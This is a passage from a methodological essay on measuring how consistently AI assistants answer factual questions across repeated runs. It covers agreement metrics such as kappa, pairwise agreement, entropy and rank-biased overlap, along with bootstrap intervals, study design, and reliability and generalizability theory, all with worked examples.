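The last rule is probably closest to how a reader would see these answers, but it does not always produce consistent groups. "More than a thousand" is compatible with both 1,214 and 5,000, which contradict each other. A reasonable compromise is to set a tolerance for each question before collecting any runs, put answers that only give a bound in a separate group, and also report the result under one stricter and one looser rule.

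Software makes mistakes when applying these rules. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common tools on pairs of answers, with a score of 1 meaning that both answers say the same thing. Models trained to detect entailment gave an average score of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Sentence encoders, which compare texts by their general similarity, gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

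*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that separating answers that agree exaggerates disagreement, while merging answers that differ conceals it. It cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and the most common error was putting long-winded refusals in separate groups. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Testers should therefore check a sample of both merged and separated pairs by hand.

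*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests reworded questions, avoids most of this work by labelling each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention and comparing the labels. But this method treats all wrong answers as the same. If five runs give November 4 as the date of Election Day and five give November 5, all ten are labelled "incorrect" and the system looks perfectly stable.

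### Abstentions, hedges and dates

Abstentions form their own answer group, so two abstentions count as agreeing, and an abstention counts as disagreeing with any answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored refusals and requests for clarification this way. They excluded failures of the collection software, such as error messages and login pages, because these are not answers. A system that always declines would score as perfectly stable under this rule, so a tester should report the share of abstentions next to the agreement figure.

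Testers also have to define abstention narrowly. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean factual test, found that an automatic grader too often put irrelevant answers and garbled text in the "not attempted" category. If testers treated everything in that category as the same answer, unrelated failures would count as agreement.

A hedged answer should be grouped with the answer it settles on. Haas and colleagues count "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as naming Barack Obama's daughters, while a response that lists several possibilities without choosing one counts as no attempt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also instructs its grader to ignore expressions of doubt. This is sensible for grouping, but a user who reads "probably November 3, check with your county" may act differently from one who reads "November 3". A separate label for the hedge is useful because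 it lets the tester also measure how stable the expressed confidence is.

The Norwegian law benchmark *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) is a good model for checking answers with "as of" dates. Nicolaysen asks for amounts, percentages and age limits on a stated date and compares each answer with the full history of the legal provision. An answer is outdated if it matches only an earlier value, and wrong if it matches neither the correct value nor an earlier one. The method can't detect that an answer is based on the old rule when the previous and current values are the same, because the answer is still correct. This was the case for 219 of the 880 main questions.

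A stability test can use the same idea by recording each answer's value and the time given for it, if any. "112 deaths as of 2 p.m." and "131 deaths as of 3 p.m." can both be true, but they give two users different figures, so they belong in different groups, with a note that the first is outdated. "112 as of 3 p.m." and "131 as of 3 p.m." contradict each other. A bare "112" can share a group with "112 as of 2 p.m." if the tester also reports how many answers included a time, because without one the reader isn't warned that the figure may be old.

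### How far coders disagree

People also disagree about how to group answers. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied Grok's replies to X users who had asked whether a post was true. Two people and an AI coder, Claude Haiku 4.5, each sorted the same 100 replies into four categories: true, false, mixed and declined.

| Pair of coders | Agreement, four categories | κ | Agreement when both chose true or false | κ |
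|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 84% | 0.76 | 98.6% of 72 replies | 0.97 |
| First human and Claude | 74% | 0.60 | 97.1% of 68 replies | 0.94 |
| Second human and Claude | 74% | 0.61 | 95.5% of 66 replies | 0.91 |

Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects agreement for chance. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected from coders who assign categories at random but with their usual frequencies, then

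κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

The first human chose the four categories 48, 31, 14 and 7 times, and the second chose them 46, 29, 19 and 6 times. Multiplying the two humans' shares for each category and adding the products gives a P_e of 0.34, so κ is (0.84 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.76. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply was mixed or gave a clear verdict. Claude chose "mixed" 21 times, more often than either human. The near-complete agreement in the right-hand columns is therefore real but selective, because those columns leave out the 28 to 34 replies in each comparison that at least one coder found less clear.

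Disagreement between coders can make answers look less stable than they are. If one of these humans had coded the first run of each question and the other had coded the second, about 16% of the pairs would have been coded differently even if the replies in every pair had been identical. The same coder should handle all runs of a question, without knowing which run is which, and a second coder should recode a sample.

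### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that in ten runs of a question about a registration deadline, an assistant answers October 19 seven times and October 20 twice, and declines to answer once. The groups have sizes 7, 2 and 1.

The *leading-answer share* is the size of the largest group divided by the number of runs, here 7/10 or 0.70. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how the other runs are distributed. Its lowest possible value for n runs is 1/n rather than 0, as *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) notes.

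When answers are random, the most common one usually gets more than an equal share. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which asked language models to rate healthcare scenarios ten times each, reports that the most common rating had a median share of 63% to 84%, depending on the question. It compares these shares with chance baselines of 20% for a five-point scale and 14% for a seven-point scale, but those baselines are too low. When ten ratings are chosen at random from five options, the most common one has an average share of about 38%. With seven options, its share cannot be below 20%, since at least one option must come up twice or more. The models were still well above chance, but by a smaller margin than the baselines suggest.

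*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two randomly chosen runs fall in the same answer group. If group k contains n_k of the n runs, the estimate is

Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In the example, pairwise agreement is (7×6 + 2×1 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 44/90, or about 0.49. Two neighbours who ask this assistant about the deadline have roughly an even chance of getting the same response, even though seven of the ten runs agree. Pairwise agreement is the most direct measure of what users experience, but it does not show whether one answer is clearly the most common.

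*Entropy* measures how spread out the answers are. With p_k as the share of runs in group k, it is

−Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

which is about 1.16 bits here. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and 1 bit when they are split evenly between two answers. It reacts strongly to rare answers, and its unit means little to most readers.

*Unanimity* records only whether all runs agree, and in this example they do not. It suits cases where a single deviation is serious, but it depends heavily on the number of runs. A system that gives its most common answer 95% of the time has a 60% chance of giving it in all of ten runs, but only an 8% chance of giving it in all of fifty.

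The measures can rank the same results differently:

| Split of ten runs | Leading-answer share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Unanimous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 | No |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.16 | No |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.36 | No |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.97 | No |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | No |

An even split between two answers is more stable than the 7, 2, 1 split when measured by entropy, but less stable when measured by pairwise agreement. Pairwise agreement also gives 7, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 4 the same score, though only the first has a clear leader. No single number fully describes a distribution, so the best report for one question lists the groups and their sizes. Pairwise agreement is the best choice for averaging over many questions.

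Excluding the abstention leaves a split of 7 and 2 and raises pairwise agreement from 0.49 to 44/72, or 0.61. Both figures are useful, the first for describing all users and the second for describing only those who got an answer.

Some researchers count a model as consistent even if not all its answers match. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's average accuracy only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but reduced the share of questions it answered consistently from 79% to 50%.

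The threshold is nine out of ten because a model that picks the same option 99% of the time will almost always reach it. But a model that picks the same option only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of passing, so one pass is weak evidence of how the model would do in a hundred runs.

### Correcting for chance

Fleiss' κ extends Cohen's κ to any number of coders, and testers can treat repeated runs as the coders. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this for models rating another AI system's output, with three runs on each of 30 questions. Fleiss' κ was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

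The formula is the same as Cohen's, but P_o is now the pairwise agreement averaged over all questions, and P_e is the sum of the squared shares of each category in the pooled answers. Krippendorff's α (alpha) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between runs of the same question and D_e is the disagreement expected if the answers were shuffled among the questions. It allows different numbers of runs per question and can weight disagreements by size, so that 1,214 and 1,200 count as closer than 1,214 and 12,140.

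Neither coefficient makes sense for a single question, because there are no other questions from which to estimate chance agreement. For the ten runs above, Fleiss' κ is −0.11 and α is 0. Any other split of ten runs gives the same values, unless all ten answers agree, in which case both are undefined.

Even with many questions, a coefficient can be very low when nearly all answers agree. The two people who checked the 180 lists for Busch-Geertsema and colleagues agreed on 178 of them, or 98.9%, yet Cohen's κ was 0. One marked every list as correct and the other marked 178. Someone who always says "correct" would agree with the second person 98.9% of the time without looking at the lists, so P_e equals P_o. For the first items, which both people always marked as correct, κ was undefined because its formula gives 0 divided by 0.

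The same thing can happen with runs. Suppose a tester asks an assistant twice whether each of 100 claims is true or false, and the two verdicts match for 90 claims. If half of all the verdicts are "true", P_e is 0.50 and κ is 0.80. If all 90 matching pairs are "true", then 95% of all verdicts are "true", P_e is 0.905, and κ is −0.05. Users are equally likely to get matching verdicts in both cases.

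Chance-corrected coefficients, such as κ and α, measure whether the answer depends more on the question than on the run. This matters for an assistant that gives verdicts, because one that always says "true" is stable but useless. Raw agreement measures how often two people who ask the same question would get the same answer. For verdicts from a fixed set of categories, testers should report raw agreement, either κ or α, and how often each category occurred.

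For open questions, correcting for chance agreement makes little difference. Unrelated questions rarely share an answer (a date is hardly ever given as a governor's name), so P_e is close to 0 and κ is close to raw agreement. Adding more unrelated questions would raise κ slightly even if the answers were no more stable.

### Comparing lists

Many answers are lists, such as the candidates in a race or the countries leading a medal table. Two lists rarely match completely, so testers usually score how similar they are. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used three scores:

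- *Jaccard overlap*, the measure that Schulte and colleagues applied to cited sources, is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. It ignores order.
- *Rank-biased overlap* gives more weight to agreement near the top.
- *First-item agreement* is 1 if both lists start with the same item and 0 otherwise.

To calculate rank-biased overlap, let A_d be the share of items that the top d places of the two lists have in common. The score is

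(1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d,

summed over all depths d. The parameter p can be read as the probability that a reader who has seen one item goes on to the next. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues set it to 0.7, so this imagined reader looks at 3.3 items on average. Because real lists end, they used a version that extends the agreement seen so far to the places beyond the end.

The next table compares three lists with the list "Norway, Germany, Italy", using p = 0.7.

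| Second list | Jaccard overlap | Rank-biased overlap | First-item agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Norway, Italy | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Norway, Italy, Germany | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Norway, Germany, France | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1 |

The right score depends on the question. Order doesn't matter for "Who is running for governor?", so Jaccard overlap is suitable. For "Who is leading the medal table?", only the first item matters. Rank-biased overlap is a compromise for questions where users read from the top and may stop early, but its value depends on p. All three scores can also be high despite a serious error. For example, a list that omits one of nine candidates has a Jaccard overlap of 0.89 with the complete list.

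### Estimating agreement from a limited number of runs

The formula for pairwise agreement is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true value, however few runs each test has. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that this pairwise formula is also the agreement term for one item in Fleiss' κ. The paper uses it to check whether models produce the same logical formula in five attempts.

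The shortcut of squaring the shares and adding them up overstates agreement because it also compares each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. For the ten runs, it gives 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 instead of 0.49. For only two runs that disagree, it gives 0.50 instead of 0.

The leading-answer share is also biased upwards. If a system is evenly split between two answers, the leading share averages 0.69 with five runs and 0.62 with ten. Even a share of 0.80 from five runs is weak evidence that the system has a preferred answer, because an evenly split system reaches at least that share about 38% of the time.

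Entropy, by contrast, tends to come out too low in a small sample, because the sample misses rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) borrows a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f₁ of the n runs are alone in their groups, the estimated share of the system's answers that fall in groups already seen is 1 − f₁/n, or 0.9 in the ten-run example. A standard correction based on this estimate raises the entropy in that example from 1.16 to 1.45 bits. McCabe and colleagues tested their own variant on five models and four sets of questions, taking an estimate from 100 runs as the truth. With ten runs, the variant had a smaller average squared error than the uncorrected formula in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

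### Intervals that resample questions

The right confidence interval depends on the claim. For a claim about one question, the runs of that question are the sample. If seven of ten answers match, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of matching answers is 0.40 to 0.89.

When a claim is about questions in general, the sample size is the number of questions, however many times each one is run. Runs of the same question resemble each other, and most of the variance in stability comes from differences between questions, so a thousand runs of one question provide almost no information about another. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in average agreement is the bootstrap. A computer draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, and keeps all the runs of each question it draws. It calculates the average agreement, repeats the process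 a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did this with 2,000 repetitions and got an interval of 0.65 to 0.71 for first-item agreement. If they had treated their 59,347 analysed responses as independent observations, the interval would have been about eight times too narrow. Treating each pair of runs as an independent observation would be even worse, since 50 runs form 1,225 pairs.

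Questions can also be related. Nicolaysen's 880 questions come from only 96 series, each of which follows one legal provision over the years, so the bootstrap draws whole series. A tester who asks about registration deadlines in 50 states and about five other topics should consider the same problem, because the answers to the 50 deadline questions may be stable or unstable together.

### More questions or more runs

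With a fixed number of runs, a tester who wants the average agreement should usually choose many questions and few runs of each. Suppose half of all possible questions always get the same answer, and the other half get two answers with equal probability. Average pairwise agreement is then 0.75. The variance of the estimate from Q questions with n runs each is

(0.0625 + 0.25 / (n(n − 1))) / Q,

where 0.0625 comes from differences between questions and the second term comes from chance within them. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. For a total of 1,000 runs, the approximate 95% margins are:

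| Questions | Runs of each | Margin of error for average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | ±0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | ±0.05 |
| 20 | 50 | ±0.11 |

Measuring agreement requires at least two runs per question. For fast-changing facts, somebody also has to verify the answer to each question and check that it did not change during the collection window. If this work takes as much effort as ten runs, the effort of 2,000 runs covers 167 questions with two runs each or 100 questions with ten runs each. The margins of error are ±0.07 and ±0.05 respectively, so the second design is better. It also gives some information about individual questions, whereas two runs can only match or differ. Around ten runs per question is therefore a reasonable default for measuring average agreement.

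### Close races between two answers

Finding a system's leading answer to one particular question can take far more runs. Suppose the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with a gap of g = p₁ − p₂. After n runs, the leader is ahead by ng runs on average, and the standard deviation of this lead is √(n(p₁ + p₂ − g²)). The lead grows in proportion to n but the noise grows only with its square root. For a 95% chance that the true leader is ahead, the average lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

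n ≈ 2.7 (p₁ + p₂ − g²) / g².

| Probabilities of the two answers | Gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 50 points | About 7 |
| 55% and 35% | 20 points | About 60 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | About 240 |
| 46% and 44% | 2 points | About 6,100 |

Halving a small gap between the top two answers roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. This approximation is less accurate for very small n, and the tester does not know the gap in advance. A practical approach is to start with ten runs and add more only where the top two answers are close.

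There may not be time for hundreds of runs before a fast-changing fact changes, and they would probably not be worth the effort. If an assistant gives one deadline 46% of the time and another 44% of the time, users need to know that it gives both, and it hardly matters which is slightly more common. The tester should report both shares with their intervals, without calling either one the most common answer.

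## What reliability theory contributes

Pairwise agreement measures how often two runs of a question match, but not how much more the answers would differ if people asked in their own words or on different days. Psychologists face a similar problem with exams, since a student who takes two versions of a test rarely gets the same score on both. They developed reliability theory to measure such variation, and people who test AI systems have begun to use it. Its method of splitting variation into parts works well for factual answers, but its best-known number, the reliability coefficient, can be badly misleading.

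### True scores and errors

Classical test theory grew out of work that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It treats every observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average score a person would get if the measurement were repeated endlessly. If a student would average 74 points on a spelling test and gets 79 today, the true score is 74 and today's error is +5. Over many repetitions, the errors average zero.

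In a test of an AI assistant, a question can take the place of the student, and a run the place of a sitting. A run scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the assistant answers a question correctly in 80% of runs, that question's true score is 0.8. A correct run has an error of +0.2 and a wrong run has an error of −0.8. These errors average to zero because correct runs are four times as common.

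The theory's assumptions imply that true scores and errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E)).

Suppose a system answers half of the questions correctly in 90% of runs and the other half in 10% of runs. The true scores are 0.4 above or below their mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.16. A right-or-wrong score with probability p of being right has a variance of p(1 − p), so the error variance is 0.09 for every question. Reliability is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09), or 0.64. The standard error of measurement, the standard deviation of the errors, is √0.09, or 0.3.

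### What counts as a repetition

What counts as error depends on what the tester allows to change between repetitions. Three traditional types of reliability have close equivalents in AI testing:

| Type of reliability | In an exam | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest | Students take the same test again. | The tester repeats the question in the same words. |
| Parallel forms | Students take another version of the test. | The tester rewords the question. |
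| Inter-rater | A second examiner marks the same papers. | A second grader sorts the same answers. |

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, also matches test–retest reliability to repeated prompts and parallel-forms reliability to reworded prompts.

Assistants suit a retest better than people do in one respect. According to Lee and Harris, a retest assumes, among other things, that memory, practice and fatigue have no effect, and students often violate these assumptions. Each run of an assistant starts with no earlier conversation, so only something like a cache of stored answers could have the same effect as memory.

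Parallel forms are harder to write for factual questions than for exams. Two versions of an exam can contain different items of equal difficulty, but two wordings of a factual question must have the same correct answer. "Who is leading in the count?" and "Who won?" are not parallel forms while officials are still counting votes.

Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently different people grade the same answers. The two people who agreed on 84% of Grok's replies, for example, were reading identical texts, so their agreement doesn't show whether Grok would give the same answers again.

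A high value for one type of reliability does not imply a high value for another. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine language models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Most models' answers were highly repeatable within a language but changed when the language changed. The language also affected how often the models gave a valid answer. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of the items in English but to only 6% in Chinese. Repeating the English questionnaires more often would not have revealed these differences between languages.

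### The reliability of one run and of an average

To estimate reliability from repeated runs, testers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It is the variance between questions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between runs of the same question. With k runs of each question, the estimate is

ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1)MS_W).

Here MS_W is the average variance among runs of the same question, and MS_B is k times the variance of the questions' mean scores. Suppose a tester asks five questions four times each and gets 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 correct answers. MS_W is 0.10 and MS_B is 0.825, so the ICC is 0.725 / 1.125, or 0.64.

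*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied the ICC to AI systems that search the web. It ran most systems 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

They also compare two evaluations that both have an accuracy of 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with an ICC of 0.30. It is possible to translate these figures into what users would experience. If a is the average accuracy, the chance that exactly one of two people who ask the same question gets a correct answer is

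2a(1 − a)(1 − ICC).

That is about 13% in the first evaluation and 28% in the second.

Averaging several runs gives a more reliable score because chance errors partly cancel out. The average of k runs has the same true score as a single run but only 1/k of the error variance. If R is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of several runs from the reliability of one run. Spearman and William Brown both published on it in 1910, when they needed to estimate the reliability of a whole test from its two halves. If one run has a reliability of 0.60, the average of four runs has a reliability of 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86. With ten runs it is 0.94.

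Averaging over runs gives the tester a better estimate of how often the system gets a question right, but each user still relies on a single run, with a reliability of 0.60. A company could not solve this by averaging the answers themselves, since "October 19" and "October 20" have no useful average. It could make its product draft several answers and show the most common one. A single run would then include that whole procedure, and single-run reliability would still be what matters to users.

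*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, May 2026) shows how much more reliable averaged ratings can be than single ones. Three AI models each rated 552 segments of recorded call-centre conversations four times, on measures such as engagement and emotion. Of 213 measures, 31 had an ICC of at least 0.90 in all three models for a single run, and 89 did when the four runs were averaged. For one class of 11 measures, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean ICC of 0.57 for single runs and 0.83 for averages. Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that the single-run figure is the right one for live call-centre support, which has to act on one rating at a time, while averages are suitable for analysing calls afterwards.

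Rating a caller's mood requires more interpretation than giving a date, so the same values may not apply to factual questions. The gap follows from the arithmetic and would appear with any imperfectly repeatable score. The study also shows that such results go out of date quickly. For measures of personalization, the mean single-run ICC was 0.98 in Gemini 2.0 Flash but 0.85 in the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lin warns that evidence of reliability expires with each new model version.

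### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory combines all measurement error into one term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and N. Rajaratnam introduced in 1963, splits that error by source. The tester chooses an *object of measurement*, which is what the scores should tell apart, and one or more *facets*, which are the conditions that may vary. If questions are the object, then runs, wordings, times and systems can all be facets.

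Suppose a tester asks one system every question in several styles (a full sentence, a few keywords, a chatty message), at several times of the week, with several runs each time. The following variances are invented. They add up to 0.21, the total variance of right-or-wrong scores when average accuracy is 70% (0.7 × 0.3).

| Source of variance | What it means | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The system finds some questions easier. | 0.100 |
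| Wordings | One style gets more correct answers overall. | 0.010 |
| Times | The system does better overall at some times. | 0.010 |
| Questions × wordings | A style helps with some questions and hurts with others. | 0.030 |
| Questions × times | Some questions become harder at certain times, and others do not. | 0.020 |
| Runs | Answers differ although everything else is the same. | 0.040 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that there are no other interactions.

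Two coefficients follow from this table. The *relative* coefficient suits a tester who wants to rank the questions, for example to find the topics on which the system does worst. If one style of wording lowers every question's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so only the interactions and the runs count as error:

0.100 / (0.100 + 0.030 + 0.020 + 0.040) = 0.53.

The *absolute* coefficient suits a tester who wants to know the level, such as whether the system answers a question correctly at least 95% of the time. An overall shift now matters, so the variances for wordings and times also count as error:

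0.100 / 0.210 = 0.48.

A tester who used only one wording at one time would get a much higher ICC, 0.150 / 0.190, or 0.79. The effects of that wording and that time on each question would be the same in every run, so they would look like lasting differences between the questions.

Testers can also use the table to plan how to distribute their runs. Each source of error shrinks only if the tester varies that source. Ten runs in one wording at one time would raise the relative coefficient from 0.53 to 0.65, while ten runs spread over five wordings and two times would raise it to 0.83. The Spearman–Brown formula would predict 0.92 for ten runs because it assumes that every run has an independent error, but runs in the same wording share the error that comes from that wording.

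A tester who wants to compare products can instead make systems the object of measurement. Differences between questions then affect every system equally, so they don't add to the relative error, but a question that is hard for only one system does. The tester's purpose determines which variance counts as signal and which as error.

### High agreement within one configuration

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how far apart the coefficients can be. In its example, language models rate how appropriately 120 learners of English phrased a written request. Three models each rate every response five times under each of four versions of the instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The data are simulated, with variances that Kishore chose in advance, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

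Kishore compared the five runs of each combination of model and instructions and found that Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was between 0.91 and 0.94, a range most researchers would consider excellent. But when differences between models and instructions counted as error, the relative coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74, and the absolute coefficient was 0.67. Disagreement between models about which responses were better was the largest source of error, at 9.5% of the variance, while variation between runs made up 6.7%. Using five runs of one combination raised the relative coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four ratings from two models and two sets of instructions raised it to 0.88.

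The figure of 0.74 measures how similar the ratings would be from any competent model. For someone who always uses the same assistant, generalizability theory treats the system as *fixed*, so its peculiarities count as part of the true score. Only the instructions and the runs then count as error, and Kishore's variances for a single model give a relative coefficient of about 0.84. A tester who reports on one product should use this narrower version and say so.

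### A true score is not the truth

Despite its name, a "true score" is only the long-run average of the scores, so it includes any error that every repetition shares. Lee and Harris explicitly reject the idea that it is the real value of the thing a test is meant to measure.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, the fifty runs that all name a minister who left office three weeks ago each score 0. The question's true score is also 0, so by the theory's definition these wrong answers contain no measurement error. Lin compares stable but meaningless scores to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time.

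A shared bias can even raise the coefficient. Kishore simulated models that favoured longer responses, with ratings that exceeded human ratings by an extra 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for each additional 9.5 words. These differences counted as signal in the coefficients because they recurred in every run and every model. Only a comparison with human ratings revealed the bias.

Hardy and Kim's *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports a similar result with real data. Sixteen language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and their ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with those of trained experts. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much the students went on to learn. The choice of model and instructions accounted for only 15% of the error, so averaging over more models and instructions would have left most of it in place.

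Another problem is that factual answers usually can't be averaged. An assistant that answers October 19 in 70% of runs, October 20 in 20% and gives no answer in 10% has a distribution of answers but no true score. The tester has to convert the answers to numbers, usually by scoring each one as right or wrong.

### The coefficient depends on the choice of questions

Exams exist to tell people apart. If everyone in a class is equally good at spelling, a spelling test cannot rank them, and its reliability coefficient will correctly be low. But someone who asks an assistant a factual question wants a correct answer, and wants other people to get the same one, rather than a way to tell easy questions from hard ones.

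The invented systems below show the consequences. The last column gives the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong.

| System | Average accuracy | Reliability | Chance of matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time on half the questions, 10% on the rest | 50% | 0.64 | 82% |
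| Right 70% of the time on every question | 70% | 0 | 58% |
| Right 99% of the time on every question | 99% | 0 | 98% |
| Always right on every question | 100% | Undefined | 100% |

The reliability coefficient is 0 for a system that is right 70% of the time on every question, because the true scores do not vary and all the variance is error. It is also 0 for a system that is right 99% of the time on every question, although almost all of its users get correct answers. It is undefined for a perfect system, just as κ is undefined when every verdict is the same.

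A tester can also change the reliability coefficient without changing the system. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time on each of 100 questions. If the tester adds 100 questions that the system always gets right and 100 that it always gets wrong, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.71, even though the answers to the original questions are as unstable as before.

This concern also arises in practice. Mustahsan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a set of questions that can require many steps and tools. On its hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But these figures imply that two runs of GPT-4o on the same question were either both right or both wrong about 91% of the time, compared with about 82% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs agreed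 more often because it was nearly always wrong. Its wrong answers may well have differed from each other, which right-or-wrong scores cannot show.

Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can mean that the questions differ too little in difficulty. Yet when one part of a larger AI system is replaced with another, they recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. Following this rule would mean rejecting a move from the first system in the table to the fourth, which raises accuracy from 50% to 99% but lowers reliability from 1 to 0. The rule will probably become less useful as systems improve, because there is little variance between questions when a system answers almost all of them correctly.

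### When the facts move

A retest also relies on the true score staying the same between the two occasions. Most exams can meet this condition. A student's spelling, for example, changes little in a few days. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that language models' sensitivity to prompts, settings and context already strains the assumption that traits are stable. With fast-changing questions, the correct answer can also change between tests.

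Suppose a tester asks two assistants how many people each of three floods has displaced, and asks again the next day.

| | Flood A | Flood B | Flood C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest official figure, first day | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Latest official figure, second day | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

One assistant always gives the latest official figure. Its answers on the two days have a correlation of −0.5 because Flood A has gone from the lowest figure to the highest. The other assistant repeats the first day's figures on the second day, so its correlation is 1. The out-of-date assistant would therefore count as perfectly reliable on a test–retest coefficient, and the accurate one as completely unreliable.

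Scoring each answer against what was correct at the time removes part of the problem, because the accurate assistant then gets full marks on both days. But the chance of a correct answer can itself change with the news. In the first hour after a resignation, most web pages still name the old officeholder, so a system may be right in 40% of runs. A day later it may be right in 99%, so a single true score for that question would not describe either period.

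Including time as a facet only partly solves this. Generalizability theory treats the occasions in a test as a random sample from a larger set of acceptable ones, so a few can represent the rest. But answers collected on an ordinary day don't represent those given in the first hour after a resignation, and a tester cannot repeat that hour to get a larger sample. It is safer to report results separately for quiet periods and for the period just after a change.

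### Why the variance components are still useful

These objections apply mainly to the ratio, which compares the error with the spread between questions. They are much weaker against the separate variances, known as *variance components*. Cronbach introduced the widely used coefficient alpha in 1951. In *My current thoughts on coefficient alpha and successor procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004), he recalled that by the time he and his co-workers had developed generalizability theory, they were no longer mainly interested in coefficients.

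For right-or-wrong scores, the components have a direct meaning for users. The chance that exactly one of two people gets a correct answer is twice the sum of the components that can differ between them. The invented variances from the earlier example give these results:

| Two people ask the same question | Components that can differ | Chance that exactly one gets a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
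| In the same words at the same time | Runs | 8% |
| In the same words at different times | Runs, times, questions × times | 14% |
| In different words at the same time | Runs, wordings, questions × wordings | 16% |
| In different words at different times | All except questions | 22% |

Only the first row measures answer stability. The other rows show how much wording and timing add. None of the figures depends on the variance between questions, so a tester cannot improve them merely by choosing questions that differ more in difficulty. They still depend on which questions the test includes. If half of the questions are ones the system always gets right, disagreement will be lower, but people who ask that mix of questions will also see less disagreement.

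Lee and Harris point out that the standard error of measurement depends much less than the reliability coefficient on which group takes the test, and they recommend estimating it separately for different score levels. If a system gets a question right in 70% of runs, the standard deviation of a single score is 0.46. If another system gets it right in 99% of runs, the standard deviation is 0.10. When each system is equally likely to get every question right, reliability is 0 for both, but the standard errors show that the 99% system is much steadier.

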